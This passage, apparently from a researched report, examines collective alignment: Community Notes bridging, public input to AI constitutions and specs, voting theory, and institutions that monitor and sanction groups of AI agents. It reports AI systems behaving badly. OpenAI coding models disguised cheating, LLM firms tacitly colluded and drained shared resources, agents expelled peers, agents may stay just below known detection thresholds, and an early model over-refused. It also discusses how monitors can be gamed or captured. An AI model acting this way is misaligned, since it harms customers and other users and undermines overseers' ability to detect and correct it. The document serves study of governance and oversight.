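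The second division strongly affects which notes people see. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement along the second division, but only 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. Adding a second dimension to the model would not be enough to get the more divisive notes published, because their intercepts would still be low. X would have to decide whether a note should win agreement across both divisions, which is stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which is more lenient. X says in its documentation that the model uses one dimension "to avoid overfitting", which means learning patterns that are only noise, and that the company expects to add more dimensions as the data grow.

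Speakers of small languages have a simpler problem, a shortage of raters. X published 7.8 per cent of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9 per cent of notes overall, but the gap disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings. Of the ten language groups they studied, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate after this adjustment. Recruiting more raters would probably help Greek speakers more than improving the formula would.

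Groups can also coordinate their ratings. Bridging makes this harder than inflating an ordinary vote count with fake accounts, because a note needs support from accounts that usually disagree. But Selvam and colleagues used past data to show that a coordinated group could sometimes fake such agreement. They say X has since added defences against this. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority kept helpful notes from appearing. X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can look for such weaknesses, but attackers can study the same data.

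### Rewarding answers that opponents accept

Bridging could change how developers train models on human feedback. Suppose 70 of 100 raters lean one way on gun control. They give one answer an average rating of 0.9, and the other 30 give it 0.2. Both groups give a second answer an average of 0.65. The first answer has the higher average across all raters, 0.69 against 0.65, so ordinary training would push the model towards the majority's view. A developer could instead fit the Community Notes model to the ratings and use each answer's intercept as the reward. The two sides would then count equally, and the second answer would score higher, 0.65 against 0.55, before subtracting the overall average from both.

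X has tried something close to this for one narrow task. The Community Writer uses two models, one of which, CN Grok, was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. Another customised Grok model predicts whether a proposed note will be published, and the program drops notes that seem unlikely to be. Since publication depends on support across viewpoints, this training rewards bridging at least indirectly. The results are encouraging, but Miller and colleagues say their comparison of writing techniques is limited, so it is hard to know how much the extra training contributed.

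Extending this to a general assistant would require collecting many more ratings, because most of an assistant's answers get none. X effectively requires at least ten ratings before it publishes a note, and it can place raters on its line only after they have rated many other notes. A developer could have a second model predict people's ratings, as the Habermas Machine does, with the same risk of misjudging unusual views. It may be more practical to use bridging to choose a short list of principles and then train the assistant on those. Anthropic has tried this with Polis, as the next section describes.

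A model trained to please both sides might also learn to omit anything that either side dislikes, including well-established facts about vaccines or climate change. Miller and colleagues' program has some protection against this because a note has to correct a specific claim and cite sources, whereas a chatbot can usually give a vague answer.

Bridging also can't fix problems that raters don't see. Raters with opposing politics would have been no better than anyone else at noticing the disguised cheating by OpenAI's programming models, and might well have agreed that the work was helpful.

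## Letting the public help write the rules that AI models follow

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a model constitution, ranked their suggestions with Polis, and trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe this was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The project is a good test of the target claim because the researchers published most of the choices they made on the public's behalf.

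### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

The participants matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. They learned that their answers would become rules for an AI chatbot, then voted on statements about how it should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. Staff also made decisions at every stage of the process.

| Stage | Result | What staff decided |
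|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 1,002 people | To admit only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it |
| Voting | 1,127 statements, 38,252 votes | To start with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution |
| Moderation | 275 statements | To remove duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to act on |
| Selection | 95 distinct ideas | To match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution |
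| Rewording | A public constitution | To merge similar statements and turn them into instructions beginning "Choose the response that" |

The recruitment rule excluded people who pay no attention to AI, because pilot participants who knew nothing about AI had submitted confused or off-topic statements. But AI may still affect the excluded people.

Some of the moderation decisions are out of date. The moderators removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because a chatbot had no way to report anything. An agent with an email account can send a report, so whether the AI should do so is now a real question.

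The selection rule probably mattered most. Polis found two opinion groups, and the cut-off for its score was 0.723, equivalent to about 85 per cent support in each group (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72). The researchers reached that figure by working down the list of statements until they had as many ideas as Anthropic's constitution, because they weren't sure the training would work with a document of a very different length. They hadn't judged it to be the right amount of agreement for a rule, and if Anthropic's constitution had been longer, they would have included more of the public's ideas.

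*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on law and AI, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Most participants' views do prevail, but the process requires 85 per cent support in each of two groups, which is far more than a majority. A bar this high can leave disputes unresolved. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the project, one rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups, so the constitution does not settle this old political dispute, though the model still has to respond when a user's request raises it.

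About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described what the model should do more often than what it should avoid.

### How the public's model behaved

The researchers used Anthropic's existing method to train two models that differed only in their constitutions.

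The first versions of both models were useless. When a user typed "hey", one apologised for its previous harmful responses. The training had given too much weight to avoiding harm, and the team fixed this by adjusting that weight without changing either constitution. Anthropic says the team might not have managed the training without close help from the people who invented the method.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
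|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means raters preferred one model about 53 per cent of the time. The difference in harmlessness was barely significant. Its direction is also unclear, because Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability.

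Oddly, the public's model matched Americans' own answers to opinion surveys less closely than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because it declined political questions more often. The participants had asked for an impartial model, which need not share their opinions. The model was more willing to answer questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

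These examples suggest that the constitution made a difference, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, found that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained on constitutions follow specific principles. The team also reused training prompts chosen for Anthropic's constitution, which it now thinks was probably a mistake. Some of the public's principles may have had little to do with any of those prompts, and a principle about disability, for example, can hardly shape a model if the training never raises the subject.

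### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. One of the teams developed moral graph elicitation, the method used to ask Americans how ChatGPT should respond to a girl considering an abortion.

OpenAI then ran its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people. These informed some of the changes it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, and it plays much the same role as Anthropic's constitution.

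OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed in August. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Participants were given between 5 and 20 prompts each on sensitive subjects, and they ranked four possible answers to every prompt and explained their rankings without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

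People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data that included human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. Running the same model without the Spec would help to show how much the Spec contributed.

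OpenAI used both a researcher and a reasoning model to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. The researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, while the model drafted its own and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but one person couldn't read the responses of a million people.

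OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't practical. The news site LLMBase, in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), summarises the result as an update to the guidelines on political content. During the review, OpenAI staff weighed risks that the study had never put to participants, such as the risk that looser rules would make mass political manipulation easier. Staff may well have been right to worry, but participants had no chance to hear that argument and reconsider, as members of a citizens' assembly would. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

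### Why values are hard to combine

Even a company that wanted to do exactly what the public asked would face a mathematical problem. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a one-sided political post. The chatbot could write the post, write it but add the other side's case, or refuse. Three voters rank these options.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write it | Add the other side | Refuse |
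| 2 | Add the other side | Refuse | Write it |
| 3 | Refuse | Write it | Add the other side |

The third voter would rather keep chatbots out of politics but dislikes being lectured even more. Two of the three voters prefer writing the post over adding the other side, two prefer adding the other side over refusing, and two prefer refusing over writing the post. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

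Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore pick the winner. If the first vote is between writing the post and adding the other side, writing wins, then loses to refusing. If the first vote is between adding the other side and refusing, adding wins, then loses to writing.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule can't fully solve this. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

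1. It works whatever rankings people submit.
2. It ranks all the options without going in circles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Majority voting breaks the second condition, and rules based on points usually break the fourth. Suppose a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1. If three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, then B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If those two people move C to last place and rank B, A, C, then A wins with 8 points to B's 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

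A designer has to give up one of the conditions or change the kind of question. Collective Constitutional AI asked people to agree or disagree with each statement rather than rank them, so Arrow's theorem doesn't strictly apply. But something like the fourth problem remains. Polis forms its opinion groups from the votes on every statement, so votes on one statement can move another above or below the cut-off. Voting on statements separately also doesn't settle which should prevail when two conflict, and Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model.

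### Ways round the problem

The simplest remedy is to offer fewer options, since a majority vote between only two can't go in a circle. But whoever draws up the shorter list gains some of the power that the vote was meant to share. Circles also can't occur if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. In the chatbot example, adding the other side's case might count as the middle option. Only the third voter would then rank the middle option last, and the circle would disappear if nobody did.

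Another remedy is to collect more than rankings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OpenAI's 2025 study, used participants' ratings of what a good answer should do. On a question about universal basic income, for example, people could rate citing real trials and taking a clear side, each on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The study ended up with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

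Unlike rankings, ratings show how much people care, but one person's 8 may be another's 5, and people who exaggerate get more influence. Designers also have to decide how much the number of people who rate a criterion should count. Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of that number. A criterion that 16 people rated 8 on average gets a weight of 16, while one that a single person wrote and rated 10 gets a weight of 10. Using the square root instead would give that person much less influence, because the first weight would rise to 32 and the second would stay at 10.

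In a follow-up with 982 people, the method's scores predicted which of two answers a given person preferred a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They matched the crowd's overall ordering of pairs of answers about 75 per cent of the time. A shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, did about as well. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants, because it keeps the highest-rated criteria and drops those that conflict with them.

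*Generative social choice*, which another of OpenAI's grants supported, deals with minorities more directly. It uses a language model to produce a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20. The model looks for a statement that some group of 20 would strongly endorse, assigns those 20 to it, and repeats the search among the other 80. If the model searches well and predicts people's views correctly, the final list guarantees that no 20 people are all poorly represented when a single other statement would have suited every one of them better.

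Bridging does not give this protection to small minorities like the wheelchair users in the earlier transport example, who made up a tenth of the participants. If they agreed among themselves, a proportional list of ten statements would have to include one that represented them.

A list of rules that represents everyone may contradict itself, though, and a model has to give each user one answer. OpenAI has suggested that future models could have several sets of defaults reflecting different values. This would work for tone or for how to discuss religion, but not for a request to track somebody's phone, because the person being tracked has no say in which defaults the user picks.

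### Public choice at every stage

A constitution is only one of the things that shape a model. Sarkar and Faik list many others that companies control, including who rates the model's answers, how the company settles disagreements between raters, and which harms it prioritizes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, May 2026) proposes using social choice at every stage of building a model.

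The public would first consider whether to build an AI system at all. Before a company develops a program to filter job applications, for example, the people the program would affect could set limits on bias that it must meet before anyone uses it. If five people want minimum accuracies of 80, 85, 90, 92 and 99 per cent, the group could adopt the middle figure, 90. The person who wants 99 couldn't raise this figure by demanding 100, but could raise an average that way.

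Later stages need other methods. People could vote on the mix of sources in the training data. When raters disagree about a label, developers could keep all the answers instead of only the majority's. For technical choices such as a model's design, people might only rule out options they find unacceptable, perhaps because they use too much energy. Bachmann and colleagues concede that developers could easily cite technical requirements as a reason to ignore the public on these choices.

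They also propose ways to test a finished system. It receives a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of everyone with a stake, and produces an answer Y:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

One test is whether anyone gets a worse answer by stating a preference than by staying silent. Testers could try many requests and count how often this happens. But a system that ignored everybody would pass, because stating a preference would make no difference. Bachmann and colleagues identify this problem in a rule that the system treat everyone equally, and this test has the same problem. Their proportional standard is better, because it requires that a group with 20 per cent of the stakeholders be able to influence at least 20 per cent of the decisions.

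The proposal is a framework that nobody has yet used to build a model. It also leaves open who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each should have. Bachmann and colleagues propose settling these questions democratically, for instance through a council with expert advisers, but someone would have to choose the council.

### What has reached the models people use

Public input has so far changed deployed models only slightly. In the clearest case, Anthropic said in its 2024 *Model Card Claude 3* that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from Collective Constitutional AI to Claude's constitution. The rest of the public constitution remained a research result.

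In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the constitution with a much longer one that explains the reasons behind its guidance. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, describes the new version as 79 pages long and the old one as a short list of principles. Anthropic calls the new document crucial to training in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Longer explanations may well help a model handle unfamiliar cases, but they are harder to assemble from votes on single sentences.

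Anthropic still consults people, but more loosely. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks in 2026 with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One session led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misbehaviour fell markedly on several tests, although the pause itself may have helped as much as the reminder. The company hopes that such conversations "might inform" the constitution. They are a good way to collect ideas, but the participants don't decide what the constitution says. The company also asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, according to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026). Many wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers are useful to the company but don't settle how a model should behave when values conflict.

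OpenAI has probably made more changes in response to the public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits many revisions to public feedback, which includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as organised studies. According to the same document, any employee can propose a change, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final text.

The effect of this public input on the models' behaviour is harder to determine, because a new sentence in a published document may change a model a great deal or not at all. In March 2026, OpenAI released tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. It could use them to compare a model's behaviour before and after a change that the public proposed.

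### Consultation without power

Critics of public consultation have long warned that it can make a decision look shared when it isn't. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban policy, described an eight-rung "ladder" of participation. She put consultation on the fourth rung and classed it as tokenism, because people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. They have real power over the decision only on the top three rungs.

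Both companies' programmes fit her description of consultation, because the companies chose the participants and the questions and kept the right to reject the answers. OpenAI says that public proposals are less likely to succeed if they concern higher levels of the Model Spec's hierarchy. Users can't override the rules at the top levels, only the defaults at the lower ones, so the public has the most influence over behaviour that each user can already change.

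This arrangement has a reasonable defence. The top-level rules include limits on help with weapons, and few people would want a survey of 1,000 volunteers to loosen those. The companies have also been more open about their methods than they had to be. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published the votes and the code, so anyone who dislikes the cut-off can try another and see which statements would be included.

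Publishing the reasons for decisions is the easiest improvement. A company could promise to answer every proposal that passes a set level of support, and to explain each refusal. OpenAI did part of this in 2025 by describing changes it had declined as well as those it had adopted. Publishing reasons doesn't transfer any power to the public, but it gives journalists and rivals something to criticise. LaCroix argues that people affected by an AI system also need ways to contest and reshape decisions about it after it is in use.

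A company could go further by giving an assembly a binding mandate. It would commit in advance to adopt whatever the assembly decides on certain questions, such as how a chatbot should discuss elections, while keeping other questions for itself. Unless a contract or law enforced this commitment, the company could drop it when it became expensive. But in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Nicolas McMullan and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that in the United States, government regulation of what AI constitutions contain raises problems under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

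Outsiders could also rate how much power a process gives the public. Bachmann and colleagues describe a scale for this, the Democracy Levels Framework, which runs from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. A published rating would make it harder for a company to present a survey as a vote. But the framework doesn't specify which decisions should be democratic, so a company could earn a high rating by letting the public control its chatbot's tone while deciding alone when a new model is safe to release.

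## Rules, monitoring and sanctions for groups of AI agents

A model constitution can shape a model during training, but it carries no penalty if the model later ignores it. Human societies usually back their written principles with institutions that assign roles, publish rules, watch for violations, punish them in proportion, and let people appeal and make amends. These institutions can change what people do without changing what they want, as when a driver who enjoys speeding slows down near a camera. Several groups of researchers want to build similar institutions for AI agents, and a few have tested them.

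### Lessons from human societies

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Each user of such a resource gains by taking more, like the ten assistants in the earlier example, so many economists expected users to ruin it unless a government or private owner took charge. Ostrom found that many communities had avoided this under rules of their own. She identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted:

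1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. The people bound by the rules can help change them.
4. Monitors answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users have cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
8. Large systems have several layers of organisation, with smaller groups inside larger ones.

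*From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies these principles to AI. For the ten assistants, a register could set the boundary, a log could monitor usage, and an assistant that took too much would get slower service before it lost access. But Ostrom's villagers often knew one another and expected to go on living together, whereas AI agents may be anonymous and last only minutes.

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, argues in her 2025 talk *Alignment is social* that societies align people through courts, customs and other institutions, not by giving everyone the same preferences or averaging the ones they have. Through these institutions, people reach shared judgements about which behaviour is acceptable and adjust their own to fit. Someone who loves loud music at 3 a.m. can still turn it down. Hadfield therefore wants AI agents that can recognise and follow a community's norms,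 training that rewards models for justifications that hold up in debate, and human juries to oversee what models do.

Her approach could help in situations that no rule anticipates. But a community can agree on something terrible, as many once did in accepting slavery, and an agent that is good at fitting in would go along with it.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, are less confident that agents can absorb norms. They use Sue Crawford and Ostrom's distinction between norms and rules. For example, a norm might be that firms should choose their output independently, and a rule would add a penalty for not doing so, such as a warning followed by a fine. They argue that training and prompts give AI agents only norms. People often follow norms out of conscience or concern for their reputation, but AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so Pierucci and colleagues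 want to rely entirely on formal penalties to secure compliance.

### A public graph of rules and penalties

Their design has four main parts.

1. A public *governance graph* lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another.
2. A component called the Oracle compares public data with the rules and opens a case when it finds signs of a violation.
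3. A component called the Controller applies the penalty, but only if the graph allows that step.
4. A log records every case and penalty, and nobody can alter past entries.

The graph also includes ways back, so a fined agent can regain good standing by behaving well.

A penalty deters a selfish agent only if the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the penalty, *S*, is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. In the ten-assistant example, taking an extra unit brought a net gain of 4, so if the monitor catches only half the violations, the fine has to be at least 8. If the monitor takes several rounds to catch an offender, the fine has to cover the gains from all those rounds.

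Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach scales better than checking agents, because a group of 100 agents contains 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, while the designers need to check the graph only once, however many agents join. This is too optimistic, because checking the graph includes checking that each penalty exceeds the possible gain, which depends on what the agents can do. A new agent that is better at hiding its actions also lowers *p* for the same graph.

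### Two firms that divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested the design in a simulated market. Two AI agents each ran a firm, and both firms could make the same two products. In each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as their combined output of it rose. They could not communicate, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits.

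Suppose each product's price is 100 minus the total number of units of it made, and each of two firms can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, each makes about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other. The price is about 63, and each firm earns 722 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can make 30 units, sell them at 70 and earn 900. The firms can divide the products this way without discussing it, and customers pay more as a result.

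The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the market for each product became, compared with what competition would produce. They calculated concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example, this sum rises from 0.54 under competition to 1 when the firms divide the market, an increase of 86 per cent. They classed any increase above 80 per cent as severe collusion.

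The experiment ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their prompts banned colluding, dividing the market and restricting output. In the third, the Oracle and Controller enforced the rules. Fines rose from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a persistent offender could lose access to the market for several rounds.

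| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, three of which paired models from different companies. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The ban was a rule in a prompt, and the study did not test constitutions used in training.

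The agents did not always obey the rules, and the Controller often had to enforce them. Across 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, or almost five fines per run, and suspended firms 12 times. It took at least one of these actions in 81 of the runs.

### What the market experiment built in

The institution had several advantages in the experiment. The Oracle had access to every quantity and price, the Controller could always collect its fines, and neither firm could leave the market or trade elsewhere. The researchers also refined the detection thresholds in pilot runs and chose the penalties after trying several versions in the same kind of market. They then made the final comparison on new runs, which guards against picking a lucky result but doesn't show that the settings would work in a different market.

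Under enforcement, the agents faced the threat of fines and also received a notice each round with their standing and advice to diversify across products. The written ban was the same every time and gave no feedback. Some of the improvement may have come from the repeated, specific advice, and a comparison using the same notices without fines would help separate the effect of the advice from that of the fines.

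A more serious problem is that the Oracle checked for specialisation and concentration, which the researchers also used to measure success. In the example with two products, each firm could make 15 units of each. The price would still be 70, and each firm would earn 750, more than the 722 it would earn by competing. But neither firm would specialise and their market shares would be equal, so the study's score would show no collusion. The Oracle also checked for firms whose quantities stayed too similar, which might catch this version, though the firms might avoid detection by varying their output.

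The fall in profits doesn't show whether customers gained, because the fines also reduced profits. The result is good evidence that penalties can stop AI agents from doing what a detector looks for, but weaker evidence that penalties stop collusion, especially by agents that can talk privately, as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game did.

### Which rules keep a shared resource alive?

Joint restraint is harmful among firms in a market but necessary among users of a shared resource. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that AI agents already share "artificial commons" such as computing power, codebases and public databases.

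Without rules, agents often exhaust such resources when supplies are tight. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Together, the copies needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it. All three models tested kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow by up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round. When it could regrow by only 9.17, its average shortfall from the level at which it regrows fastest was between 39 and 58 per cent.

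The agents could have avoided this by cutting their flexible demand or contributing more of their own surplus. The researchers calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the previous round's. At 90 per cent, selfish users would have drained it about as badly as the agents did. The agents' behaviour therefore resembles impatience as well as selfishness. The agents also couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, while most of Ostrom's fishers could do both.

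*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the most detailed test of self-government. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round to survive. They can propose laws written as short computer programs, such as catch limits, fines or the removal of a member. A checker tries out each law and shows the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect automatically and stays in force.

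In the plentiful version, the fishery can supply 50 units a round and the agents need 35. In the tight version, the fishery has just enough fish for the whole game. In the scarce version, the supply falls to 28, which can feed only four agents. Each row in the table covers 40 runs spread over eight models.

| Fishery | Arrangement | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving |
|---|---|---|
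| Plentiful | No laws | 52.5% |
| Plentiful | Laws by majority vote | 75.0% |
| Tight | No laws | 5.0% |
| Tight | Laws by majority vote | 5.0% |
| Scarce | No laws | 0.0% |
| Scarce | Laws by majority vote | 2.5% |
| Scarce | One agent can pass laws alone | 15.0% |
| Scarce | Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 27.5% |
| Scarce | Majority vote, with a treasury of 100 units | 27.5% |

Self-government seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, the improvement could easily be due to chance. It made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

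Extended reasoning and a treasury both reached 27.5 per cent, but with very different effects on the agents. All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning expelled members, who then didn't count as starving. With a treasury, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the treasury, but in the scarce fishery there was usually too little to share.

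The wording of a proposal also had a large effect. Rehm took one expulsion law and changed when it would take effect. When it applied at once and the preview named the agent who would be expelled, 8 per cent of votes favoured it. When it applied later and the preview named nobody, 55 per cent did, although most voters mentioned the removal in their written reasons. Designing the ballot could therefore give someone as much influence as writing the law.

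The agents' votes also depended on procedure. In a separate test, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters were told that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, all of which were missing in this case. Support fell by only 10 points when they were told that the agent would not survive.

### When agents punish one another

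Letting members punish one another is simpler than setting up an enforcer, and in human experiments it tends to increase cooperation. It has worked badly with AI agents so far. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) used a standard game in which four agents get 20 points each and decide how much to put into a shared pot. Each point in the pot gives every agent 0.4 points. An agent that keeps all 20 ends up with 12 more points than if it had contributed them, whatever the others do. But another agent can spend 4 points to take 12 away from it, which cancels the gain.

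Bin Tareaf could compare play with and without punishment for nine models. For four of them, final contributions were lower with punishment, in one case by about half of the initial 20 points. Contributions tended to fall most for the models that spent the most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found that punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. It reports that agents that contributed more could be punished more, although one model tended to punish those that contributed little.

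This may explain why enforcement did better in the market experiment. The Oracle opened a case only when the data met fixed conditions, and both firms could see what would restore their standing. By contrast, an agent that loses points after contributing generously learns to contribute less.

The punishment results may not hold for the best current models. All of Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and some were very sensitive to how choices were presented. In another game, swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. More reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. It helped in Rehm's scarce fishery, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in a game where agents can choose between a group with sanctions and one without.

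Leaving each agent to restrain itself is a weak alternative to shared limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that respect a shared resource quickly lose out to agents that don't, and concludes that the limits need to be part of the shared system.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose institutions on a much larger scale. They start from the *patchwork hypothesis*, which holds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of narrower agents rather than in one system. AGI here means AI that can do any task people routinely do. A network of agents could produce a financial report, for example, even if no single agent in it could. One agent could assign the work, another could find company filings, a third could extract the figures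 and a fourth could analyse them.

They think cost will push development in this direction, because a cheap specialist is often good enough. A network like this might also grow without any company designing or testing it as a whole. Overseers would have to look for indirect signs, such as groups that routinely solve a wide range of problems their members can't solve alone.

The hypothesis is plausible, but part of the case for it is out of date. The paper cites evidence that most models could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours, and the best models can now handle much longer ones. A single general system now looks like a more plausible alternative to the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues say their safeguards would also be useful if several general systems interacted.

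They propose a controlled market for agents with four layers of protection.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Restricted contact with the outside world, charges for harming others, automatic halts |
| Safety of each agent | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, test attacks |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, international standards |

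One proposed charge is a high fee for adding near-duplicate text to a shared database, because near-duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Careful agents may be slower and more expensive than careless ones, so the market would also issue safety certificates that let careful agents charge more.

Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each of four layers misses one attack in ten and the failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. If one attack in 100 can fool all four, the risk is at least 100 times higher. Nobody has built the full system, so there is no evidence about which case is more realistic. The design also requires every agent to be individually aligned before it enters the market, so it is a complement to individual alignment, not an alternative.

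### Who monitors the monitors?

An enforcer that can fine and suspend agents is worth corrupting. Pierucci and colleagues address this by publishing the graph and keeping a permanent log, so that outsiders can check whether the Controller applied only the listed penalties. This would expose an invented penalty but would help less against a bad rule or a mistaken detector. Tomašev and colleagues add several independent bodies with power to investigate and intervene. They recognise that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could capture the whole system and use it as a weapon, and they don't claim to have solved this.

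Many agents act too quickly for people to check each decision, so some overseers would have to be AI systems, which may share blind spots with the agents they judge.

The two proposals also disagree about secrecy. The governance graph is public so that agents know the consequences of their actions and auditors can check them. Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers secret and change them, much as financial auditors do, because they expect advanced agents to stay just below any threshold they know about. But it is hard to appeal a penalty without knowing what triggered it. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the forbidden conduct and the penalties, keep the thresholds secret, and let an independent reviewer see them when someone appeals. The market experiment gave firms a way to recover their standing but no hearing to contest a fine.

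### Penalties for agents that can be copied

An AI agent's owner can evade a sanction by deleting the agent, starting a copy under a new name, or having another agent act for it, whereas a suspended fisher can't come back as somebody else. If a harmful result comes from a long chain of agents, it may also be unclear which one to punish. The market experiment avoided these problems because each firm had one known agent.

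Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an identity that others can't forge, linked to a verified legal owner. Any agent it created would be linked to the same owner. This would make it harder to escape a ban by launching a copy, at least in a market that admits only registered agents. It would work less well against shell companies, stolen credentials or agents that do business elsewhere.

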